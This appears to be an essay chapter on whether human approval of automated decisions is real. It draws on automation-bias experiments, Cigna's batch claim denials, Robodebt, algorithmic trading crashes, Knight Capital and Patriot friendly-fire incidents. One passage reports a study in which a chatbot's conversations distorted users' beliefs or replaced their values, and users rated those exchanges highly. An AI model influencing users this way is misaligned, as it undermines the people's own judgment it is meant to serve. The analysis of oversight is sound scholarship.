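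People may also have a role because they disagree about what a good decision is. Researchers can count the answers people corrected or spoiled only if somebody has decided which answers are right. In the medical studies, the right answers came from expert panels or published guidelines, whose standards leave things out. Wu and colleagues told their experts to rate only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that their scoring penalises a missing test more than an unnecessary one, which favours AI systems that list everything. A doctor who skips a test because an elderly patient doesn't want it loses points but may have made the better decision.

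Part of the gap between doctors and AI may therefore reflect what the researchers chose to score. The rest could still be a real difference in performance, since almost anyone would agree that a doctor who forgets a necessary drug has made a mistake.

As an example of a decision that should stay human, Jadad describes a senior clinician discussing irreversible options with a cancer patient and her family. An AI might predict more accurately how long she would live with each treatment. But no prediction can settle whether she should accept months of sickness for a chance of living longer, because that depends on what she wants from the time she has left. This gives the patient a strong claim to make the decision, but it doesn't show that the doctor, rather than an AI, must choose the drug or the dose.

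## Does a person who must approve a decision really make it?

Most experiments so far have given people a case, some advice and enough time to think. But someone whose job includes approving decisions may get hundreds of cases a day, nearly all of which the machine has already got right. Her signature will be on every decision, including those she would have refused if she had looked properly.

### Seventy-two seconds

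Suppose a benefits agency sends an officer 400 cases to approve in an eight-hour day. She has 28,800 seconds, or 72 for each case if she takes no breaks. If a proper review takes five minutes, the day's cases need 2,000 minutes of work, which is more than 33 hours. The agency is asking one person to do the work of more than four. In general:

reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per review ÷ 480

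Unless the agency hires more officers or sends each of them fewer cases, the officer has to shorten her reviews, and the standard can drop without anyone announcing it. She might give every case 72 seconds, enough to read the recommendation and glance at the file. Or she could review 96 cases properly and sign the other 304 unread. If she picks the 96 at random, she will catch only about a quarter of the errors she could have caught with enough time, but she will learn how often the system goes wrong. Either way, the agency records 400 approvals by a qualified person. The same arithmetic applies to officers who approve military targets and programmers who approve an AI agent's actions.

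A low rate of refusals doesn't prove that the officer has stopped checking the cases. If the officer reviews 400 cases a day and the system is right in 99 percent of them, a perfect reviewer would overrule it only four times a day.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Hiring four officers would solve the problem of time but leave another, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operators whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

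People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automated system is also hard because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of watching he may handle the controls like a beginner. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never learn how. The most reliable systems may therefore need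 the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice can't solve. If the plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding when the computer is wrong. She called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". For the operator to follow its decisions in detail, the computer would have to use methods and a speed that he can keep up with, even if others work better.

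Only some of this applies to an office. An operator who takes over a running plant needs to know what it has been doing, and in Bainbridge's time some came in up to half an hour before their shift to find out. A benefits officer can open a file without that preparation. She also handles each file herself instead of watching a screen, so the half-hour limit on attention may not apply to her. But rare errors and unused skills are as much a problem in her job as in a control room.

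Keeping reviewers vigilant also becomes more expensive as errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a thorough check takes effort that the officer values at $1, always reveals any error, and earns her a bonus for each error she finds. If one case in 20 is wrong, a bonus of $20 is enough to make checking worth her while. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the agency has to offer $1,000. That may still be worth paying where one error can ruin somebody, but an agency that bought the system to save money will be reluctant. The article suggests that organisations are better off with AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, because reviewers then know where to look.

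### When the advice is wrong

Experimenters usually measure automation bias by deliberately giving people bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

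*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians' diagnostic scores averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

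A third experiment used puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave seven puzzles to 359 people and let two thirds of them consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

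| People | Comparison | Score in the comparison | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Right advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Right advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Physicians with AI training | Advice without planted errors | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Puzzle solvers | No AI | 45.8% | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer accepted it about 80 percent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a fairer measure, although it includes puzzles where people didn't ask for help. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

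A cited source can make a reviewer more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the AI cited a source that seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been wrong accepted its correction 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without such a source. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when it came with such a source, compared with 92 percent without one.

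The effect of time pressure is less obvious than the 72-second figure suggests. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, the experts did half the images under time pressure. Bad advice turned correct estimates into wrong ones at a rate of about 7 percent, with or without time pressure. But hurried experts relied on the AI more, and when it misled them, their estimates were further from the truth. Shaw and Nave likewise found that a 30-second limit made people less accurate without making them reliably more likely to accept wrong answers. Neither experiment tested a pace that leaves people no time to look at the case at all, but the administrative record includes an example.

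There are good reasons not to apply the worst of these figures to ordinary work. A product that got 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, or half of them, would make far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. It isn't clear which way the high error rate biases the results, since frequent errors might make people suspicious and rare ones might make them complacent. The participants matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing tasks outside their jobs. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work.

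A trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors copy what a chatbot tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. This is reassuring about doctors who can talk to and examine the patient themselves, but less so about a reviewer who sees only the file the system prepared.

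### Losing the skill to judge

A single session can't show what happens to people who work with AI for months. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, AI help designed for immediate efficiency was associated with greater reliance over time, especially when the system gave direct answers instead of helping people deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The essay doesn't say how large the effect was. An agency that counts cases closed per day would see the early gain but could easily miss the later loss, because nobody counts the errors reviewers overlook.

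Spatola's finding concerns people who still have the system in front of them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI help. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the tool arrived and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

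A fall of six percentage points within months is large, but the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. We also can't tell from it whether the doctors had lost skill at recognising adenomas or had got used to waiting for the tool to point them out. The difference matters because a habit of waiting might disappear after a few weeks without the tool.

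Experiments with other tasks support this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse on their own. Reviewers in particular need to recognise when they can't judge a case and should pass it to somebody who can. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice admit ignorance less often, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

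### Asking a chatbot how to live

Some people hand even private decisions to a chatbot, though no agency sends them these decisions for approval or sets them a quota. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They looked for exchanges that might distort users' view of reality, replace their values with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their values. For example, some users had Claude write a whole message to a partner and appeared to send it word for word.

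Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they increased over the period studied. At a rate of one in 2,000, a million conversations a day would include 500 severe cases. Users also rated these conversations higher than others. This complicates Cowen's argument that AI systems will evolve to please the people who choose them, because a chatbot can please people by making their decisions for them.

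The researchers mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards, and the count is weak evidence about milder influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the opinions the writers held. Such a writer approves every sentence and may sincerely say that the view is her own.

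People have always asked friends, priests and lawyers what to do, and someone who follows good advice after thinking about it has still made her own decision. But a friend advises only a few people. If millions put the same question to one chatbot, a change its developer makes to the model can shift all their decisions at once.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-documented case of people approving decisions too fast to review them involved no advanced AI. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a system called PXDX that the American health insurer Cigna used. PXDX checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was one Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny.

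The doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing fifty took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, which is nearly 80 doctors working full-time for the two months.

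Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and didn't deny anybody care, because the reviews took place after treatment. But some patients did have to pay. One, a doctor himself, was billed about $350 for a vitamin D test and got the denial overturned after a long appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal, so the doctors who signed the denials would seldom have learned of a mistake.

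A Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds didn't have time to read the recommendation, so she can't have weighed it and trusted it too much, as automation bias would require. The company had built a process in which her judgment played no part, but it needed her signature because a doctor was expected to review such denials under state laws. This is a clear example of the argument's fourth premise, that the person stays in the process but the approval is nominal.

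The case doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, and a simple list may well have matched Cigna's coverage rules most of the time. People at Cigna chose the list and the pace, so the case also doesn't show that the doctors would have been powerless under a different employer. Better AI might have read the patients' records and denied fewer legitimate claims, but Cigna could also have used it to extend the same process to expensive claims that a simple list can't handle.

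### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed people from a different stage of the process. It was meant to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. The software took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency.

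Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income for those 13 fortnights. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. The government demanded money back from people who couldn't disprove such figures, which sometimes required payslips several years old.

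Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for the actual pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week because it dropped the slow staff investigation and left recipients to do the checking.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income this way didn't fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, so no court settled the point, and the scheme kept issuing debts to other people. The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. In its 2023 report, the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel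 mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt shows that keeping the power to set goals and take decisions back, as delegation requires, protects nobody if the people who hold that power don't use it. Caseworkers and recipients lost their part in the decisions, and Carney's rulings changed the outcome only for the people whose cases he heard. Robodebt is poor evidence that machines take control away from governments, because its software did a division that a clerk could do on paper, and ministers and senior officials could have stopped it on any day.

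### Can a signature make things worse?

Having an officer approve each debt, a natural remedy for Robodebt, would probably not have fixed it. With 72 seconds a case, the officer would have seen an income figure from the tax office and a lower one from the recipient, both correct, and would probably have approved the debt. The government could then have told the public that a trained person had checked every debt.

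Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, makes this objection in general terms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, for reasons like those above, and that the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. When such a system fails, the blame falls on the officer who signed instead of the agency or vendor that chose it. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that its reviewers can perform the proposed oversight. The public would then have a say before the agency could use the algorithm.

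Green is right that a signature can't fix a bad rule, and Robodebt's flaw was in the rule. His proposal would have forced the government to defend income averaging before it sent any letters. But it moves the problem of nominal approval from officers to committees, since a committee can also approve a report it hasn't read. And an officer with enough time might still spot an applicant whose circumstances nobody foresaw when they wrote the rule. Keeping the officer is reasonable where an agency can show that she improves outcomes.

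### Reviews that change outcomes

Several experiments suggest how an agency could make its reviewers more effective. Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for people without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Feedback is also harder to give in a benefits office, where the right answer may emerge years later or never.

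Telling people about AI's weaknesses seems to achieve less. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had some high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students accepted wrong suggestions for maths puzzles about half the time, and reading the text didn't lower that rate. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a much longer course, and the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points, although the trial can't show how they would have done without the course.

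A warning attached to the particular case works better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of those recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The average rating from three other language models set the color of each light, so the doctors did better because they had machine guidance on where to look. If all three models miss an error, the green light may leave the doctor less watchful than she would have been without it.

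Other designs ask people to decide before they see the system's advice, or make the advice easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on bad advice when they must decide first, but an officer who does this has to give every case the full five minutes. Explanations help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A system that refuses a benefit because of one payslip could show the officer that payslip with the figure highlighted, and she might confirm it in twenty seconds. But the highlighting doesn't help her find a payslip that the system overlooked.

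An agency could also plant cases it knows to be wrong and count how many the officer catches, which would at least show whether her approval is nominal. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting only a few cases, and letting the officer know to expect them, may avoid this loss of trust because she can attribute the errors to the test instead of the computer.

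Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills from fading by running the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. The officer could likewise judge 20 of her 400 cases each day with the recommendation hidden. At five minutes each, these would take 100 minutes and leave her one minute for each of the other 380.

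## What happened when trading became too fast for people?

A benefits agency could let a claim wait five minutes to give its officer more time, but an offer on an electronic stock exchange may disappear within a few thousandths of a second. However many people a trading firm hired, they couldn't approve each trade in time. Firms faced this problem in the 2000s, and exchanges kept detailed records of what followed.

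### Which decisions moved to machines

For most of the twentieth century, people on a trading floor agreed on trades by voice or hand signal. Electronic exchanges replaced the floor with a computer that matches buyers and sellers. In 1997, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched an electronic market for the E-mini, a contract on the future value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the order with the best price in this market trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. A program that reacts a millisecond sooner than its rivals at the same price therefore gets the trade.

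Some trading programs only carry out a person's decision, for example by selling a fund manager's million shares in small pieces. Others choose what to buy and when. High-frequency trading firms use this second kind to buy and sell very often, and they hold little at the end of the day. In January 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reported that estimates typically put these firms' share of stock trading at half or more. In 2015 Richard Haynes and John Roberts, economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported on automated trading of every kind in futures. They found that over the previous two years it was on at least one side of almost 80 percent of trading in currency futures, but less than 40 percent in farm products.

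People still chose the strategies, set limits on what each program could risk and supplied the capital, while exchanges and regulators wrote the rules. People are out of the loop on a single trade, because the exchange completes it before anyone can object, but they are on the loop over a whole afternoon, because staff can watch the results and switch a program off.

### A race among machines

Firms kept paying for more speed long after trading had become too fast for people. One private cable built in 2010 cost $300 million, as Romero (2015) notes in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. It cut the round-trip time for data between Chicago and New York by about three milliseconds.

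Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured what the winners of this race gain. They compared the E-mini in Chicago with a fund that trades around New York and tracks the same index. The two prices should move together, but when one jumps, the other briefly lags, and a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011.

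The profit from a typical gap hardly changed over those years. Suppose good news in Chicago makes the fund worth ten cents more, while a firm in New York still offers it at the old price. The first trader to accept that offer gains ten cents, whether she takes 97 milliseconds or 7. Faster traders close the gap sooner, but its size depends on the news.

The firm that made the offer will try to cancel it, but the exchange handles messages one at a time. If it is racing nine equally fast firms that want to buy, it loses nine times in ten. It protects itself by offering everyone slightly worse prices, so ordinary investors pay for part of the race. Like the two banks that both delegate, each firm has to buy speed because its rivals do. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later counted such races in the shares of large British companies. The races occurred about once a minute for each share, most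 often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and made up about a fifth of all trading.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. The firm with the outdated offer would usually have time to cancel it. If it didn't, the nine buyers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up towards the new value. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster than everyone else would help only if news broke in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which would happen one time in a thousand.

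In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also predicted that firms would offer to trade larger amounts under this system, which would make sudden crashes less likely. But a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react, so the auctions would change which programs profit without bringing people back into individual trades. An exchange would have to hold its auctions minutes or hours apart to do that.

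### Crashes that last 25 milliseconds

Programs that trade within milliseconds can also move prices within milliseconds. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes too quick for people to react to. To count, a price had to move at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or at least twelve per trading day across the market. Two of them lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it.

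Swings that lasted longer than a second had the mix of sizes familiar from ordinary markets, with many small moves and a few very large ones in a regular proportion. Once Johnson and colleagues included shorter swings, this pattern broke down. They interpret the change as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, and they explain it with a model. Each of N traders picks a strategy by looking at the last m price moves, and the model contains 2^(m+1) different strategies:

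strategies per trader = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

A program that must act immediately can't consider much history, so m is small. If m is 3, 100 traders share 16 strategies, about six to each, and traders with the same strategy buy or sell together. If m is 10, there are 2,048 strategies, so traders seldom share one and their orders partly cancel out. When traders crowd into a few strategies, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, so 100 times as many traders would make the swings 100 times as large. In the uncrowded market, the swings grow only with the square root of the number of traders, so the same increase would make them ten times as large.

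The data show prices but not who traded, so the all-machine market is an inference. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations may fit, and Golub, Keane and Poon offered one in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They attributed most such crashes to a type of order that takes every offer on one exchange down to a set price, without first checking whether another exchange has a better price. A single large order of this kind can run through ten prices in milliseconds, so a crash doesn't require many programs to act alike. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr likewise find that liquidity, the supply of offers to trade against, plays the dominant role.

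These findings weaken the claim that crowds of similar programs cause the swings, but they don't affect the point about reaction time. Whatever causes a crash, nobody can intervene if it is over in 25 milliseconds.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A larger crash that day lasted long enough for people to watch it. The timeline is based on the official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and uses New York time.

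| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency firms and others buy at first. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency firms sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The E-mini falls about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent. |
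| 2:45:28 | Buyers' remaining orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's computer stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to recover. |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to where it was before the fall. |

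Officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the seller was Waddell & Reed. Once in the twelve months before the crash, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, with people entering some of the orders by hand. This time it used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Volume rose when other programs began passing contracts back and forth, so the company's program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the company had given its machine a target that stopped matching what the company wanted.

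High-frequency firms mostly traded as usual during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between these firms' trading and price changes was the same as on the previous three days. But all the intermediaries together, including slower ones, never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale of 75,000.

Researchers still argue about the causes. The data company Nanex, for instance, disputed that the big seller had pushed prices down. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The crash and recovery had taken 36 minutes. The official report came out almost five months later and didn't mention him. Wiener had warned that people might understand what a machine did only when it was too late to matter.

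The exchange's computer imposed the five-second halt without anyone ordering it. It does this when a chain of waiting orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders. The CFTC said soon after the crash that this lets new orders in "to restore liquidity and balance". The market then reopens with an auction. Nobody can find out in five seconds why prices are falling, but people had decided in advance that trading should stop in such a case.

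SEC and CFTC (2010) report that prices began to rebound when trading was halted. The timing suggests that the halt helped, but buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices, and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45.

Some firms had also set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the risk. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed offers to buy just when sellers needed them, and a few shares in large companies sold for a cent. People had been too slow to prevent the trades at the most extreme prices, but the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed.

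### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Human slowness was only one cause of the best-known failure of a single firm, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, a technician installing new software in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated that code. The old code had also lost the counter that tracked when an order was complete.

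On 1 August the server received 212 customer orders and sent trades for them without stopping. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and ultimately lost over $460 million.

Staff had a warning well before that. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled old code, but nobody acted on them because they weren't designed as alerts. When trading began, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. While the system kept trading, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. That activated the old code on those servers too.

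Forty-five minutes was enough time for Knight's staff to shut the system off, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would not have required faster staff or a correct diagnosis.

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that required such limits and required a firm's chief executive to certify each year that its controls complied. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar mistake. This looks much like nominal oversight by the people who were supposed to be in control.

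Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). It lost far more from the errors themselves, and by July 2013 it had merged with another trading firm. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that careless automation gets punished fits this case well, partly because the errors cost Knight money within minutes.

### Pauses, price limits and delays

Within weeks of the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. From 2013 they phased in price bands, which forbid trades too far from a share's recent average price. The bands are designed to rule out sales at a cent, but pauses can create new problems. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, nearly 1,300 pauses interrupted trading, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders price a fund by looking at the shares it holds, which is difficult when trading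 in some of them has stopped.

Circuit breakers, which halt a whole market after a large fall, also have a mixed record. In March 2020 they stopped American share trading for 15 minutes on four separate days. Trading resumed smoothly each time, but on three of those days the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people with time to think may conclude that prices should fall further.

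China's circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, did worse. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market on its first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Investors seem to have rushed to sell while they still could. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

Some exchanges have tried to reduce the reward for speed by deliberately delaying orders, and the effect depends on who has to wait. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, so that it can update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader takes advantage of them. Edwin Hu, in a 2018 working paper for the SEC, found that trading costs fell after IEX became a full exchange. A Canadian exchange, Alpha, let some firms that post offers skip its delay, which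 gave them time to withdraw those offers. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found that this harmed trading conditions in the wider market.

Few exchanges have chosen frequent auctions as their main system. Taiwan's stock exchange held them every few seconds but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, Cboe runs auctions that last up to a tenth of a second alongside its ordinary market. The big American stock exchanges still trade continuously for most of the day, and they earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have a reason to keep traders competing on speed.

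### What people kept

Speed excluded people from individual trades, and none of these reforms brought them back. But people kept the power to set and change the rules. Exchanges cancelled trades, for example, and China withdrew a bad rule within days. This supports the view that people can delegate fast decisions and stay in charge, provided that someone connects the limits to the machine beforehand, which Knight failed to do.

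The comparison with advanced AI is limited because trading programs had narrow tasks. Knight's software could divide an order into pieces, but it couldn't argue for a higher risk limit or draft the firm's reply to a regulator. An AI agent that runs a fund might do both, and might also choose the strategy. People kept those decisions when trading sped up, but we can't infer from the history of trading whether they would keep them if AI could make them too.

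Markets are also unusually easy to govern with rules. Prices show within seconds that something is wrong, every order passes through an exchange that can refuse it, and officials can cancel a bad trade the same evening. Military planners who fear a "flash war" between automated weapons have no exchange that could pause both sides and no way to reverse a missile strike.

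## How far have people been taken out of military decisions?

Long before banks or benefits agencies had AI, armed forces let some weapons fire without a person approving each shot. They did this first in defence against aircraft and missiles, which can arrive too fast for people to respond by hand.

### Seconds to stop a missile

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at a kilometre a second. The missile will hit in 20 seconds. If the ship's defences take six seconds to launch an interceptor, the crew has less than 14 seconds to notice the threat, work out what it is and decide whether to fire, because the interceptor also takes time to reach the missile.

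SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traces automatic air defence back to the Second World War and found it in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. Its *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) reports that Rapier, then Britain's main air defence system, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. These systems generally recognise a threat by its path and speed, so people make the main judgment in advance, when they set the criteria. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire by themselves, under human supervision, when an attack leaves too little time for a person to respond.

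### What supervision meant for Patriot

The American Patriot system can defend against both aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. In 1992, Hawley had urged the Army to be cautious with the automatic mode.

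In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power without the crew knowing.

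The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from America, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. They were in the loop and followed their rules, but they had almost no information that the computer lacked.

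Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody made the launchers ready. Days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's own sensor found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. The precaution failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what his order would do in automatic mode.

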